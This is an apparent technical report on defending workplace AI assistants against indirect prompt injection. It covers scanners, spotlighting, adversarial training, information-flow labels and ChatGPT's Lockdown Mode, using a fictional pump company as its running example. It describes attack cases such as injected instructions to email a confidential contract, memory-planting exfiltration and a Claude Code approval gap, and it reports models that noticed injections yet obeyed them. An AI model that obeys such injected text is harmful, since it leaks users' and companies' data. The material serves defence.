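Google also runs its content classifiers at this point. When a user asks Gemini, Google's assistant, about files or emails in Workspace, Google's office suite, the classifiers check the items involved. As Google described it in June 2025, the system blocks the response if all the items contain malicious instructions, drops the unsafe items if only some do, and otherwise leaves the response unchanged.

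Scanning after each question keeps the user waiting, and the pipeline has to repeat the scan every time. Scanning only the retrieved chunks shortens the wait, but a chunk may lack the heading or sentence that explains an odd paragraph.

A scanner can also wait until the model has drafted its response. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested two such checks at Google DeepMind. The "retrieved data classifier" receives the outside text and the draft, and judges whether the draft follows an instruction in that text. The "user instruction classifier" receives only the user's request and the draft. If the buyer asked for a price comparison and the draft is a command to send an email, this classifier can detect the mismatch without any information about the attack. An attacker also can't address it directly, because it never receives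 the outside text. Both checks must finish before the assistant carries out the draft.

### Why old documents need a new scan

Vendors update their scanners as they learn of new attacks, so a document that passed in January might fail if it were scanned again in June. But it may never be rescanned, because pipelines usually save computing time by processing only what has changed. They detect changes by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from the content. The indexer in *PULSAR* (2026), a search system for company documents, skips any document whose hash is the same as before. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) describes an assistant for a scientific facility that compares hashes once a day and processes only the differences. Both designs are sensible for keeping an index fresh, but if a company attached a scanner to either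 of them, updating the scanner wouldn't change any hashes, so documents already in the index wouldn't be rescanned.

A company can fix this by storing the scanner's version number beside each document's hash and rescanning when either changes. A full rescan of a large archive is expensive, so the company might start with documents that outsiders wrote and those the assistant retrieves most.

Email filters already recheck delivered mail. Microsoft's Zero-hour Auto Purge removes delivered messages that are later found to be malicious, and Microsoft plans to extend it to the Deleted Items folder in June and July 2026 (*MC1323263*, 2026). Defender classifies injections as phishing, so the purge should cover them too.

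### Kinds of scanner

| Scanner | What it takes as input | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | The text as a string of characters | Any match with a known phrase, link or hidden character |
| Trained classifier | A document or chunk, often without the user's question | One verdict or score for the whole text |
| Language model as judge | The text and written guidance, and if the developer wishes the user's request or the draft response | A verdict, with reasons if the guidance asks for them |
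| Sentence or token labelling | The text in small pieces, in some designs with the user's request | A verdict on each piece |

Pattern rules need few resources, and an engineer can add one within minutes of learning about an attack, but they catch only attacks that somebody has already described. A related filter measures perplexity, which is how improbable a stretch of text is according to a language model. It can flag strings of random characters, but Shi and colleagues expected it to do little against attacks written in natural sentences.

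A trained classifier generalises from examples, so it can recognise wording that nobody has listed. AWS suggests fine-tuning BERT, a small language model that runs quickly. A model trained to detect indirect injection has existed since at least 28 March 2024, when Zarfati (2024) announced Microsoft's Prompt Shields in public preview, so the AWS post's claim that there is no such model is no longer true.

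Prompt Shields is a classifier that developers can add to their own assistants. Microsoft trained it on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. According to Microsoft's June 2026 documentation, it can check for injections in documents in both the user's input and the response from a tool, such as a fetched web page. The attacks it covers include commands to steal or delete data, to defraud the user, and to hide or promote particular information. A supplier's injected instruction to recommend its bearings would fall into the last group. For each request, Prompt Shields reports whether it detected an attack and whether it filtered one.

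Scanning a long document with Prompt Shields takes several calls. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, written when Prompt Shields was still in preview, gives a limit of five documents and 10,000 characters in total per call. If Halvard's forty-page price list has 2,500 characters to a page, it needs ten calls. Microsoft may have raised the limit since then.

A language model acting as judge can take context into account. For example, it might allow "discard the January sheet" in a price list but flag the same words in a web page about the weather. But the judge also follows instructions, and it has to process the attacker's text. AWS warns that attackers have more ways to exploit large general-purpose models, because nobody has tuned them for this job.

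Labelling each piece separately avoids having to accept or reject a whole document. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) states the difference formally. For a text of *n* tokens *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ, the detector computes

M(*F*) = S(C(*f*₁), C(*f*₂), …, C(*f*ₙ)),

where C decides whether a single token belongs to an injected instruction and S combines these decisions into a verdict on the whole text. The pipeline can then delete the tokens that C flagged and keep the others.

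*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that removes any instruction addressed to an AI system, whether or not it looks malicious. The detector could therefore be trained on ordinary examples of instructions, without a collection of attacks. This rule suits office documents because it keeps a supplier's requests to the buyer and removes instructions to Halvard's assistant, which a supplier has no legitimate reason to give. However, the detector must infer the addressee from wording that the attacker chooses.

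### Passing, stripping, quarantining, alerting

Most items pass. For the others, the company has to choose between losing information and taking a risk.

If a scanner removes only the suspicious sentence from a document, the rest stays available, so a buyer comparing prices can still use a forty-page price list. But mistaken removals are hard to notice. If the scanner wrongly removes "prices exclude delivery", the comparison will look complete but be wrong. Quarantining the whole document by mistake loses more information, but somebody is likely to notice that it's missing and ask for it.

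*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) criticises pass-or-block scanners because they give the assistant the full text of anything that passes. It proposes that the assistant first specify what data it expects from a tool. A language model then extracts only that data, such as the part number, price and date in a supplier's offer, and the pipeline drops everything else. These fields leave far less room for an instruction than a page of prose does, although the extracting model still reads the whole page, including any injected instructions.

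An alert lets a person respond to an injection. In an undated post, Microsoft describes how Defender flags an injection found in a SharePoint file during a Copilot conversation and names the file so a security team can investigate. Google shows the user a notice with a link to an explanation.

Developers who use Prompt Shields choose between "block" and "annotate", which records the detection and lets the text through. Microsoft recommends "annotate" to those who get too many false alarms, and suggests exempting trusted sources from the scan. Both suggestions weaken the case for scanning, because a company that only annotates logs attacks without stopping them, and a company that exempts trusted sources still has to sort its sources by trust.

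### Marking outside text

Spotlighting is a way of marking outside text so that the model treats it as data. It doesn't look for attacks, so it can help even when every scanner has missed one. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions, each with a standing instruction that the model should obey nothing in the marked text.

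Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document. An attacker who learns the symbol can imitate it, so Hines and colleagues advise against this version. Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words. A line from Halvard's price list would reach the model as

Bearing^prices^rise^by^four^percent^in^March

and the standing instruction explains what the symbol means. Every word now carries a sign of its origin. The best symbol is one that never occurs in normal text, and the pipeline can delete any copies of it from the document before adding its own. Encoding goes further and converts the whole document into base64, which capable models can decode as they read.

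Hines and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, tested this on 1,000 documents containing a simple planted instruction to answer with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, datamarking reduced successful attacks from about 50% to 3.1%. In question answering, 8% of attacks still succeeded. Encoding reduced these figures to 0% and 1.8%. Microsoft advertises a reduction "to below 2%", which on this model is true of encoding but not of datamarking. Datamarking did not reduce performance on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at its tasks but left GPT-4 mostly unaffected.

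These results are for models from 2023 and an easy attack. Shi and colleagues later tested datamarking on Gemini 2.0 against much stronger attacks, and it helped only marginally, even though they had not adapted the attacks to it. A short warning placed after the outside text worked much better.

Microsoft offers spotlighting as part of Prompt Shields. Microsoft announced the preview as a way to detect suspicious instructions, but the June 2026 documentation describes only a conversion to base64. The feature was still in preview and off by default then. Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, so long documents cost more to process and may exceed the model's input limit. The model's replies also sometimes mention that the document was encoded, which can confuse users.

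### Training the model to ignore injected instructions

Scanners and marks leave the model itself unchanged. Google also trains Gemini to tell instructions from data. Shi and colleagues describe how they built the training material:

1. They generated a wide range of conversations in which the assistant uses tools such as email and calendars, and in which private information is present.
2. They used automated attack programs to write thousands of injections that worked, and inserted them into the retrieved text.
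3. For each one, they generated the response the model should have given, with the help of the warning that had done well in their tests. The user instruction classifier then weeded out responses that still followed the attacker.

They fine-tuned the model on these examples and added reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour. To check that the model had learned more than a list of forbidden actions, they tested it with tools that the training attacks had not exploited. In one of their examples, the undefended Gemini 2.0 often gives away a passport number, whereas the trained Gemini 2.5 warns the user about the attack.

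Shi and colleagues found that this kind of training caused no noticeable loss of ability on other tasks, which answers a common objection to it. They do not consider the training enough by itself, because nobody can list all possible attacks. A company also cannot rely on waiting for better models, because models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack.

### Google's update cycle

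Scanners and trained models both become outdated as attackers invent new methods. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google was keeping up with them as of 2 April 2026.

Google learns of new attacks from its own testers, automated attack programs, outside researchers it pays for reports, and public disclosures. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it is already in their catalogue, record the technique and the kind of harm, and assign it to a team. A program called Simula then generates variants of the attack. Engineers use some of these to retrain the classifiers and hold back the rest for testing. They also use the variants to harden Gemini, and they rewrite the guidance for the language models that act as judges. Because retraining takes time, they can block an urgent threat by adding a pattern rule to the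 existing system.

To measure the effect of a new defence, Google simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other Workspace applications with and without it. This is the right comparison because it isolates that defence's effect. But Google published no success rates from these tests. Gavish reports that hardening made attacks succeed less often, but doesn't give the rate before or after. The one figure in the post, a 75% increase in synthetic data generation, measures how much test material Google produces.

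The held-back variants also come from the same catalogue as the training examples, so a good score on them would show only that the classifiers recognise variations on known attacks. The outside researchers probably provide a better test of whether the classifiers recognise new kinds of attack.

### Scanning at Halvard Pumps

Under this approach, Halvard would leave all six sources connected and check text according to how it arrives. Defender would scan outside email before delivery, including mail to the shared address for orders. A supplier's PDF would wait in a holding folder until the pipeline had converted and scanned it, and the web form would send each ticket through the same classifier. Web pages can be scanned only at retrieval. The retrieval scan would also cover forwarded messages and older files that entered the index before the current scanner existed. Notes for the assistant's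 memory must be scanned when the assistant saves them, while the text that prompted them is still available for comparison.

The right response to suspicious text depends on its source. Halvard can quarantine a suspicious price list, since the buyer can open the original herself or ask the supplier for another copy. A customer whose pump has failed shouldn't have to wait for a security review, so for support tickets it makes more sense to strip the suspicious sentence from what the assistant reads and show the support worker the full text.

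The buyer could then compare suppliers with one question, using the offers, the web and Halvard's cost figures. But if an injection in one of the offers gets past every scanner, the model reads it alongside those cost figures. Whether the model then emails them to the supplier depends on how well it has been trained to resist injections.

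## The case for reading widely and limiting what the text can cause

If an injection makes the model request an email sending Halvard's cost figures to a supplier, the figures have not left the company yet. The model only produces text, here a tool's name and inputs, and ordinary software then carries out the request or refuses it. Halvard could put its main protection in that software. The assistant would read everything and sometimes follow an instruction it should have ignored, and the software would refuse the harmful action.

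### Treating the model as untrusted

Microsoft advises developers to expect some attacks to succeed. *Surviving the Perfect Storm* (2026), the companion page to a conference talk on security in Google Workspace, similarly recommends assuming that one layer of defence has failed and containing the damage.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, takes this position furthest. An operating system lets a program request any file but checks each request against rules the program can't change, and the paper proposes that developers treat the model the same way. The checking software must examine every action before it happens, and it should be small enough for people to inspect. Because the design assumes nothing about how the model behaves, it also covers harmful actions caused by ordinary mistakes.

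The paper's main argument is that attackers kept finding ways around defences built into image-recognition models and have done the same with language models. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) cites a recent case in which OpenAI's automated attack program, GPT-Red, consistently got around the defences of GPT-5.5. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always defeat defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data, and the record supports this conjecture but does not prove it.

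The paper also examines eleven attacks on real products and finds that in every one, information reached a place that a sound policy would have blocked. Because this analysis came after the attacks, it shows that suitable rules could have stopped them. It is less clear that anyone would have written those rules beforehand, especially for an assistant whose task changes every few minutes. A developer can list the permissions a phone app needs because the app does a fixed set of things, but nobody can draw up such a list for a request like "help me with my mail".

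### Trust labels, reader labels and two checks

Information-flow control supplies rules that don't depend on the task. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a version developed at Microsoft. The application labels each item with a trust level and the set of people who may read it. For example, an outside email is untrusted, while a contract may be trusted but have only three permitted readers. The software assigns and updates the labels, so the model can't change them.

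When the assistant combines two items, their labels combine too. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, write the rule as

(*R*, *t*) ∧ (*R*′, *t*′) = (*R* ∩ *R*′, min(*t*, *t*′)),

where *R* is the set of readers and *t* the trust level. Only people who may read both items may read the result, and the result is no more trusted than the less trusted of the two. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David another, only Ben and Carla may read a text that draws on both. The context as a whole carries the combined label of everything in it. Whatever the model writes gets that label as well, because the software can't tell which parts of the context the model used.

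Before the assistant uses a tool, the software makes two checks:

- **Trust:** an action with consequences may go ahead only if the label on the request is trusted.
- **Readers:** information may go to an email, chat or folder only if everyone who can see it there belongs to *R*.

With just the reader check, the assistant could send data only to people allowed to have it, but an injection could still steer it. The trust check alone would let the assistant send a secret to an outsider as long as it had read no untrusted text. Costa and colleagues treat that as the user's deliberate decision, though they note that models sometimes misread what a user wants.

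The two checks cover data that the assistant passes on directly, but not what an observer could infer from the order in which the assistant uses its tools. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would require forbidding nearly every outward action once the assistant has read anything secret.

### A request that involves a confidential contract

Halvard's buyer asks the assistant to compare a supplier's emailed offer to the company's contract with a competing supplier and send the result to the finance director. The offer contains an injected instruction to send the contract to the supplier that made the offer. The context's label changes as the assistant reads.

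| Step | Trust level of the context | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer types her request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The assistant reads the email, which the buyer, the finance director, an engineer and the supplier may read | Untrusted | Buyer, finance director, engineer, supplier |
| The assistant reads the contract, a trusted document that the buyer, the finance director and a lawyer may read | Untrusted | Buyer, finance director |

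The engineer and the supplier are excluded because they aren't allowed to read the contract, and the lawyer is excluded because she isn't allowed to read the email.

If the injection works and the model tries to email the contract to the supplier, the software blocks the email because the supplier isn't a permitted reader. Rewording the instruction or writing it in another language wouldn't help the attacker, because the software checks only the label and the address.

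The email the buyer asked for passes the reader check because the finance director may read both documents. Whether it passes the trust check depends on Halvard's policy. If the policy counts every email as a consequential action, the software blocks this one too, because untrusted text may have shaped it. If the policy requires a trusted context only for mail that leaves the company, the email goes out. The director might then receive a distorted comparison, or a phishing link from the buyer's own address. The stricter policy prevents this but also blocks the buyer's legitimate request.

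Some tools need a more careful check because they read and send in one step. A "share file" tool might open the contract and email it before the contract's label has reached the context. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore calculate the label the context would have after the call, and apply the checks to that label. They check again when the result comes back, in case it doesn't match the tool's description.

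### Why everything ends up untrusted

Labels can only become stricter, because taking the readers common to two sets can't add anyone, and the lower of two trust levels can't be higher than either. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that once one of the two checks has blocked an action, no further reading can unblock it. A single outside email can therefore stop the assistant from sending anything for the rest of the session, even a memo unrelated to that email.

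Researchers call this label creep. One remedy is to estimate which items the model used for each tool call and keep only their labels, as *Sightline* (2026) does. On an agent built with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels with a miss rate of 3.9%, counted by episode, and no attack got through the trust check. These are good figures for an estimate, but the remedy brings back some of the guesswork that information-flow control is meant to avoid.

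Costa and colleagues mention a more cautious method, which picks out the messages that influenced the model's response and has the model regenerate the response from those alone. Other designs leave the label rule unchanged and keep untrusted text away from the model that uses the tools.

### A second model that reads without tools

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the assistant between two models. One plans the work and uses the tools but never sees untrusted text. The other reads the untrusted text and has no tools. The software stores the second model's output in a variable, which the planning model can refer to without seeing its contents.

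To summarise a supplier's email for the finance director, the planning model would fetch the email into one slot, have the reading model put a summary into another, and send the contents of the second slot to the director. An injection in the email could spoil the summary but couldn't change the recipient, because the recipient comes from the buyer's request.

This protection weakens when the recipient comes from the untrusted text. If the buyer says "send the drawing to the address in his email", the attacker can supply the address, and the assistant will follow the correct steps but send the drawing to the wrong person. CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, adds checks on such values. Willison, who admits his own pattern had a flaw, says CaMeL turns the user's request into a short program and checks the inputs and outputs of each step.

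Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, explain that CaMeL records where each value came from and who may receive it, and that each tool has its own rules about what it accepts. For example, Halvard could require every email address to come from its own supplier directory. Girrens and Wang point out that the protection depends on someone writing correct, complete rules for each tool.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, hides an item from the planning model by putting it in a variable, but only if reading the item would make the label of the model's context more restrictive. FIDES can also restrict the reading model to a yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list, and the label records this restriction. A company may decide to trust a yes-or-no answer drawn from an outside email, since an attacker who controls the answer controls only one bit. That is reasonable for sorting mail,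 but if the question is whether an invoice matches an order, and "yes" releases the payment, the attacker can release the payment by forcing a "yes".

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office tasks and injections. Without the policy checks, practical attacks succeeded against all the designs in the comparison, including FIDES, so separating the two models was not enough by itself.

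AgentDojo has become too easy for some newer models. Kravchenko and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Luna, with no defence, followed none of AgentDojo's injections in 160 office runs. A perfect score with such a model is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. The FIDES result is more informative because it came from older models that did follow the injections.

Hiding text in variables can't help with a task such as "do what's on my to-do list", because the planning model has to see the list before it can choose the next step. *Language-Based Agent Control* offers a compromise in which the model that reads the text may also use tools, subject to the label checks. After reading a page from a suspicious site, the model can still take actions that the page's label allows, but any attempt to write to something that requires the user's own level of trust fails with an error.

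### Planning before reading

SPA, which Girrens and Wang published in August 2026, settles the whole plan before the assistant reads anything. The planning model runs once per request and writes the plan in a small language with six kinds of step:

- retrieve a stored result;
- call a tool;
- have an isolated model process some text;
- show something to the user;
- choose between two branches;
- repeat a step for each item in a list.

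A separate program then works out the labels for every step. If a tool call would break a rule, the program rejects the whole plan before any tool runs. If a step would show the user something the rules forbid, the program blanks out that item and lets the rest of the plan proceed. The planning model gets no second attempt after a rejection, because information about the refusal could help it work around the rules.

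SPA also tracks influence that passes through a decision. In the plan "if the email is urgent, pay the invoice", the payment gets the email's untrusted label, even though the payment contains no text from the email.

The labels stay with information that the assistant stores. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks the assistant on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep its details, which include an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user says "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". SPA gives the planning model only the stored item's type. When the plan runs, the account number returns still labelled untrusted, so a payment tool that requires trusted input rejects it.

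*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real attack of this delayed kind. An injection placed instructions in the memory of ChatGPT's macOS app, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

In SPA, a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted, even if the isolated model wrote it carefully. This prevents injected instructions from becoming trusted through a summary, but it also prevents the assistant from paying genuine invoices, since those come from outside too. Girrens and Wang report no successful attacks on AgentDojo and a 0.2% success rate on their own version with several linked requests, though their label checks also made the assistant complete far fewer tasks.

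### Recovering from a blocked action

When APPA, a system from Kravchenko and colleagues, blocks an action, it lists the ways to continue that the company's policy allows. The assistant may have to complete an earlier step, such as recording a legal clearance. An approved program may be able to remove the confidential figures. A manager or an automatic rule may approve the action, but only for that exact recipient and text. The context keeps its label, so the next email needs its own approval.

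Another remedy is to read the untrusted text in a temporary copy of the conversation, which APPA calls a child branch:

1. The assistant decides what form the answer must take, such as a ticket number and a severity from a fixed list. Free text isn't allowed.
2. The copy starts with the current label. A clean label would be a loophole, since the copy contains every secret that the conversation already contains.
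3. The copy reads the ticket, and only the copy's label becomes stricter.
4. The software checks that the answer has the agreed form, passes it back and discards the copy.

The main conversation can then keep its old label, if the company has decided to trust answers of this form. That decision carries some risk because the check covers only the form of an answer. A hijacked copy could report "low severity" for a pump that is flooding a factory. Discarding the copy also doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

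Kravchenko and colleagues saw no successful attack in 1,320 protected runs with three models, even though they encouraged the model to follow embedded instructions in half of them. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove attacks are impossible. The test also somewhat favours their system, because 600 of the runs used twenty office scenarios they had designed to exercise APPA's mechanisms.

### Asking the user to confirm

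Microsoft describes asking the user to confirm risky actions as the last line of defence. The buyer knows whether she wanted to send an email to a new address, which no label can record. But Costa and colleagues warn that people who see many confirmation requests start approving them without reading, and that an attacker can write text that persuades a user to approve.

Developers also have to choose the right actions to require approval for. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, asked for approval before running many commands that could contact an outside server. But according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Claude Code exempted one common network command by mistake, so an injection in a code file could make it send out secret keys using that command.

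A confirmation request is most useful if ordinary software displays the address, the full text and the attachments. If the model describes the email in its own words, an injection can distort the description too. Labels can reduce the number of requests, because the software needs confirmation only when one of its checks fails.

### Origin labels inside the model

All these designs leave the model unchanged. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, September 2026) describes a model with origin labels built in. The application marks every token with one of four origins: the developer's instructions, the assistant's own text, the user and other trusted content, or untrusted outside content.

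The labels affect attention, the calculation that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. For tokens *i* and *j*, the modified model computes

*a*ᵢⱼ = **q**ᵢ · **k**ⱼ / √*d* + *B*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ).

The first term is the usual one and measures how well the two tokens match, with *d* as a scaling constant. *B* is a learned adjustment that depends only on the tokens' origins, *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ. It starts as a large negative number wherever the assistant's or the user's text would draw on outside text, which gives the outside text very little influence.

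Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four open models with up to 8 billion parameters and on four sets of injections, three of which differed from the training material. On those three, attacks succeeded in at most 0.05% of cases, compared with 3 to 84% for the unmodified models. Switching off the adjustment to attention raised the rate to as much as 98% on one set, so most of the protection comes from that adjustment. An attacker with full access to the 8-billion-parameter model still succeeded in 1.44% of cases using one attack method.

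However, the training examples were easier than real office documents. Zhang and colleagues labelled the injected sentence as outside content and the document around it as trusted, so the labels marked exactly where the attack was. A real application can identify only the whole email as outside content. If Halvard labelled a supplier's offer that way, the model would suppress the prices along with the injection. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method also suppresses useful outside text. They checked the models' general usefulness with 805 everyday requests, which doesn't measure how well the models work with outside documents.

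### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

A company can also close the outbound channels without using labels. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced such a setting on 13 February for the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers versions of ChatGPT. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers set up themselves. The setting is optional, and OpenAI originally said it was for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations.

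In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages. A live request could carry stolen data in the web address it asks for, whereas a search of stored copies sends nothing outside OpenAI's network. The copies may be out of date, and some pages may be missing. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page as it stood on 31 October 2026, users also lose these features:

- Deep Research, which compiles long reports from many sources;
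- Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites;
- images from the web, and possibly other images in ordinary answers;
- network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor;
- file downloads for data analysis, although users can still upload files themselves.

The same reasoning applies to connectors. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported in June that Lockdown Mode blocked live connectors and any connector action that writes data, but still let personal accounts use synced connectors. A search of synced data stays with OpenAI, while a live connector sends the query to another company's server. Synced data can still contain an injection, so using synced connectors instead of live ones only limits how information gets out.

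Companies with managed accounts have to make more of the choices themselves, because Lockdown Mode doesn't switch off all their apps automatically. OpenAI gives administrators a ranking.

| Risk | What the app may do | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| High | Read or write in an app that the company doesn't trust | Administrators should enable only trusted apps |
| High | Write in a trusted app when it is unclear who can see the result | An attacker may be able to see it |
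| Medium | Write in a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result | Riskier than reading, because it changes something |
| Medium | Read from a trusted app | It changes nothing but can supply sensitive data |
| Medium | Search an index that the administrator manages | It can mean fewer outside requests but may expose sensitive data |

Nothing in the ranking counts as low risk. OpenAI also says that Lockdown Mode doesn't guarantee against data leaks, which may still happen through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. Memory works as usual in this mode, and users with personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat. An injection in a locked chat might therefore plant a note in memory that takes effect in an unlocked one.

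### Wrong answers

None of these limits ensures that an answer is true. OpenAI says that an instruction hidden in an uploaded file could still make ChatGPT give an incorrect answer in Lockdown Mode. In the contract example, the software would let the assistant show the buyer its comparison, because she is allowed to read both documents and because Costa and colleagues treat a reply to the user as having no consequences in itself. If the injection has made the supplier's bearings look cheaper than they are, the buyer is harmed when she signs the order.

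The attacker may not need an instruction. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes prompt injection from planting false data, such as wrong payment details. An ordinary-looking account number contains nothing for a scanner that looks for instructions to flag. A trust label can stop the assistant from paying into that account, but an employee could still read the number in the assistant's answer and make the payment herself.

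### Limits on actions at Halvard Pumps

Halvard could keep all six sources connected, and the buyer could again compare suppliers with one question. The answer would appear on her screen with a note that it draws on the suppliers' own emails, so she knows to check the prices. The software would have to stop the answer from loading images from outside servers, because an image request can send the cost figures to those servers. It would also block saving the comparison in a folder that suppliers can open, since they aren't allowed to read it.

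A plan for the comparison should put the web search before the assistant reads the cost figures. Until then, the assistant can search the live web without revealing anything confidential. Afterwards, the reader check should block live searches, because the search terms could contain those figures.

A reply to a support ticket needs a different policy. The ticket is untrusted, so a strict trust check would block every reply. Halvard could take the recipient from its customer records, let the ticket influence only the text of the reply, and use only repair records that the customer is allowed to see. An injection could then do little more than produce a bad reply to the person who wrote the ticket. A support worker would still need to read each reply before it is sent, because a genuine customer might follow wrong advice about a pump.

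## How reliably does scanning find injected instructions?

### How common injected instructions are on the web

The value of a scanner depends partly on how common injections are in the text it scans. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, counted injections on the public web. They used about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). A program searched each page, and the technical data that came with it, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Two reviewers then checked the matches, some of them in groups of near-identical cases.

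The search found 27,860 matches, of which the reviewers confirmed 12,075. The confirmed matches were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million, across 285 hosts. More than half of all the matches were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, and a scanner that relied on the same phrases would have flagged those too.

The true number is higher, though nobody knows by how much. The phrases miss subtle wording, other languages and text in images, and a site can show an injection only to AI agents and hide it from the archive's crawler. Common Crawl also contains no private email or support tickets, so the figure is a poor guide to Halvard's inbox. It may also be out of date, since Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis in which malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

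To learn more about the injections themselves, they added 3,312 from two search engines for internet-connected machines. About 87% of the combined 15,387 were invisible to a human reader. Most of these were in places a browser never displays, such as metadata, code comments and HTTP headers (technical notes a server sends with a page). About half of all the injections were in headers, which an assistant that receives only a page's text would probably never read.

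Many of the injections had been online for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Where a copy existed, 93% of pages already had an injection three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier. The sample over-represents long-lived injections, because a snapshot is more likely to catch one that stays up for a year than one that stays up for a week.

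The largest group of injections, 8,894 in all, was meant to spoil an AI system's output, usually by making it produce nonsense. There were 4,093 meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, 3,096 meant to expose visitors that were AI agents, and 1,521 meant to promote a product, a source or a job applicant. Some injections had several aims. Only 13 seem to have been meant to extract secrets, but this count may be far too low, because people trying to steal secrets have good reason to avoid well-known phrases. Site owners wrote most of the injections, often to defend their own content, so a company that detects many of them is not necessarily under attack.

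Most of these injections are also crude, and they seldom work. Only 54 templates account for 95% of them. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 different injections. Models given plain text followed the injection in 3.9% of runs. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still obeyed it, which is a good reason to have ordinary software enforce a scanner's verdict.

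### Ten hostile chunks in a million

Suppose a company scans a million chunks a day and ten of them are hostile, which is close to the rate for web pages. Its scanner catches 95% of hostile chunks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it flags nine or ten hostile chunks and about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly one alert in 1,050 is a real attack.

In general, if *p* is the share of chunks that are hostile, *r* the share of those that the scanner catches and *f* its false-positive rate, the share of alerts that are true is

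*p r* / (*p r* + (1 − *p*) *f*).

Because hostile chunks are so rare, the false-positive rate matters far more than the detection rate. Catching every hostile chunk would add an average of one true alert every two days, while lowering the false-positive rate to 0.01% would remove 9,900 false alerts a day.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true | Chance that a harmless document of 100 chunks gets a flag |
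|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 49% | 0.1% |

The last column assumes that the scanner's mistakes are independent. In practice they probably cluster in certain documents, such as security manuals, so fewer documents would get a flag but some would get many.

Staff time limits human review. If an alert takes two minutes to check, a false-positive rate of 1% creates more than 330 hours of work a day, enough for over forty people. At 0.01%, one person can check the day's false alerts in under four hours.

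Automatic quarantine needs no reviewers, so its use is limited by how much text users can do without. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an answer that draws on twenty chunks would lose at least one of them 18% of the time. That may be tolerable for public web pages, since another page often contains the same facts. It would be much worse for Halvard's price lists if one flagged chunk removed the whole document, because a 100-chunk list would be removed more than half the time.

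A company therefore needs a separate threshold for each response. Halvard could withhold a web passage at a fairly low score, quarantine a supplier's file only at a higher one, and set the threshold for human review by how many alerts its staff can read. If a person has to release every quarantined file, as in the AWS design, staff capacity also limits how many files Halvard can quarantine.

A higher threshold also lets more attacks through. The table assumes a 95% catch rate throughout, but a real scanner that catches 95% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1% will catch fewer at 0.01%, and its maker may not have measured how many. Microsoft counted almost 10,000 attempts that Defender caught in four weeks, but that count leaves out the attempts Defender missed and the harmless messages it flagged.

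### Confident scores for missed attacks

Developers usually choose a scanner's threshold by testing the scanner on a public collection of prompts. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested whether such a threshold still works when the attack is inside a document. He set each scanner to flag 1% of harmless prompts that a user might type, then kept that threshold for emails and tables with an instruction added at the end.

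He tested three released detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. He also used a small general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a judge. Sixty documents had a scam or misinformation added. Another 150 had added text that sounded harmless but changed what the model would do, for example by making it answer in another language. The remaining 778 had nothing added.

| Detector | Missed scams and misinformation | Missed harmless-sounding instructions | Flagged harmless documents |
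|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 65% | 69% | 39.7% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | 22% | 69% | 14.5% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | 90% | 97% | 2.7% |
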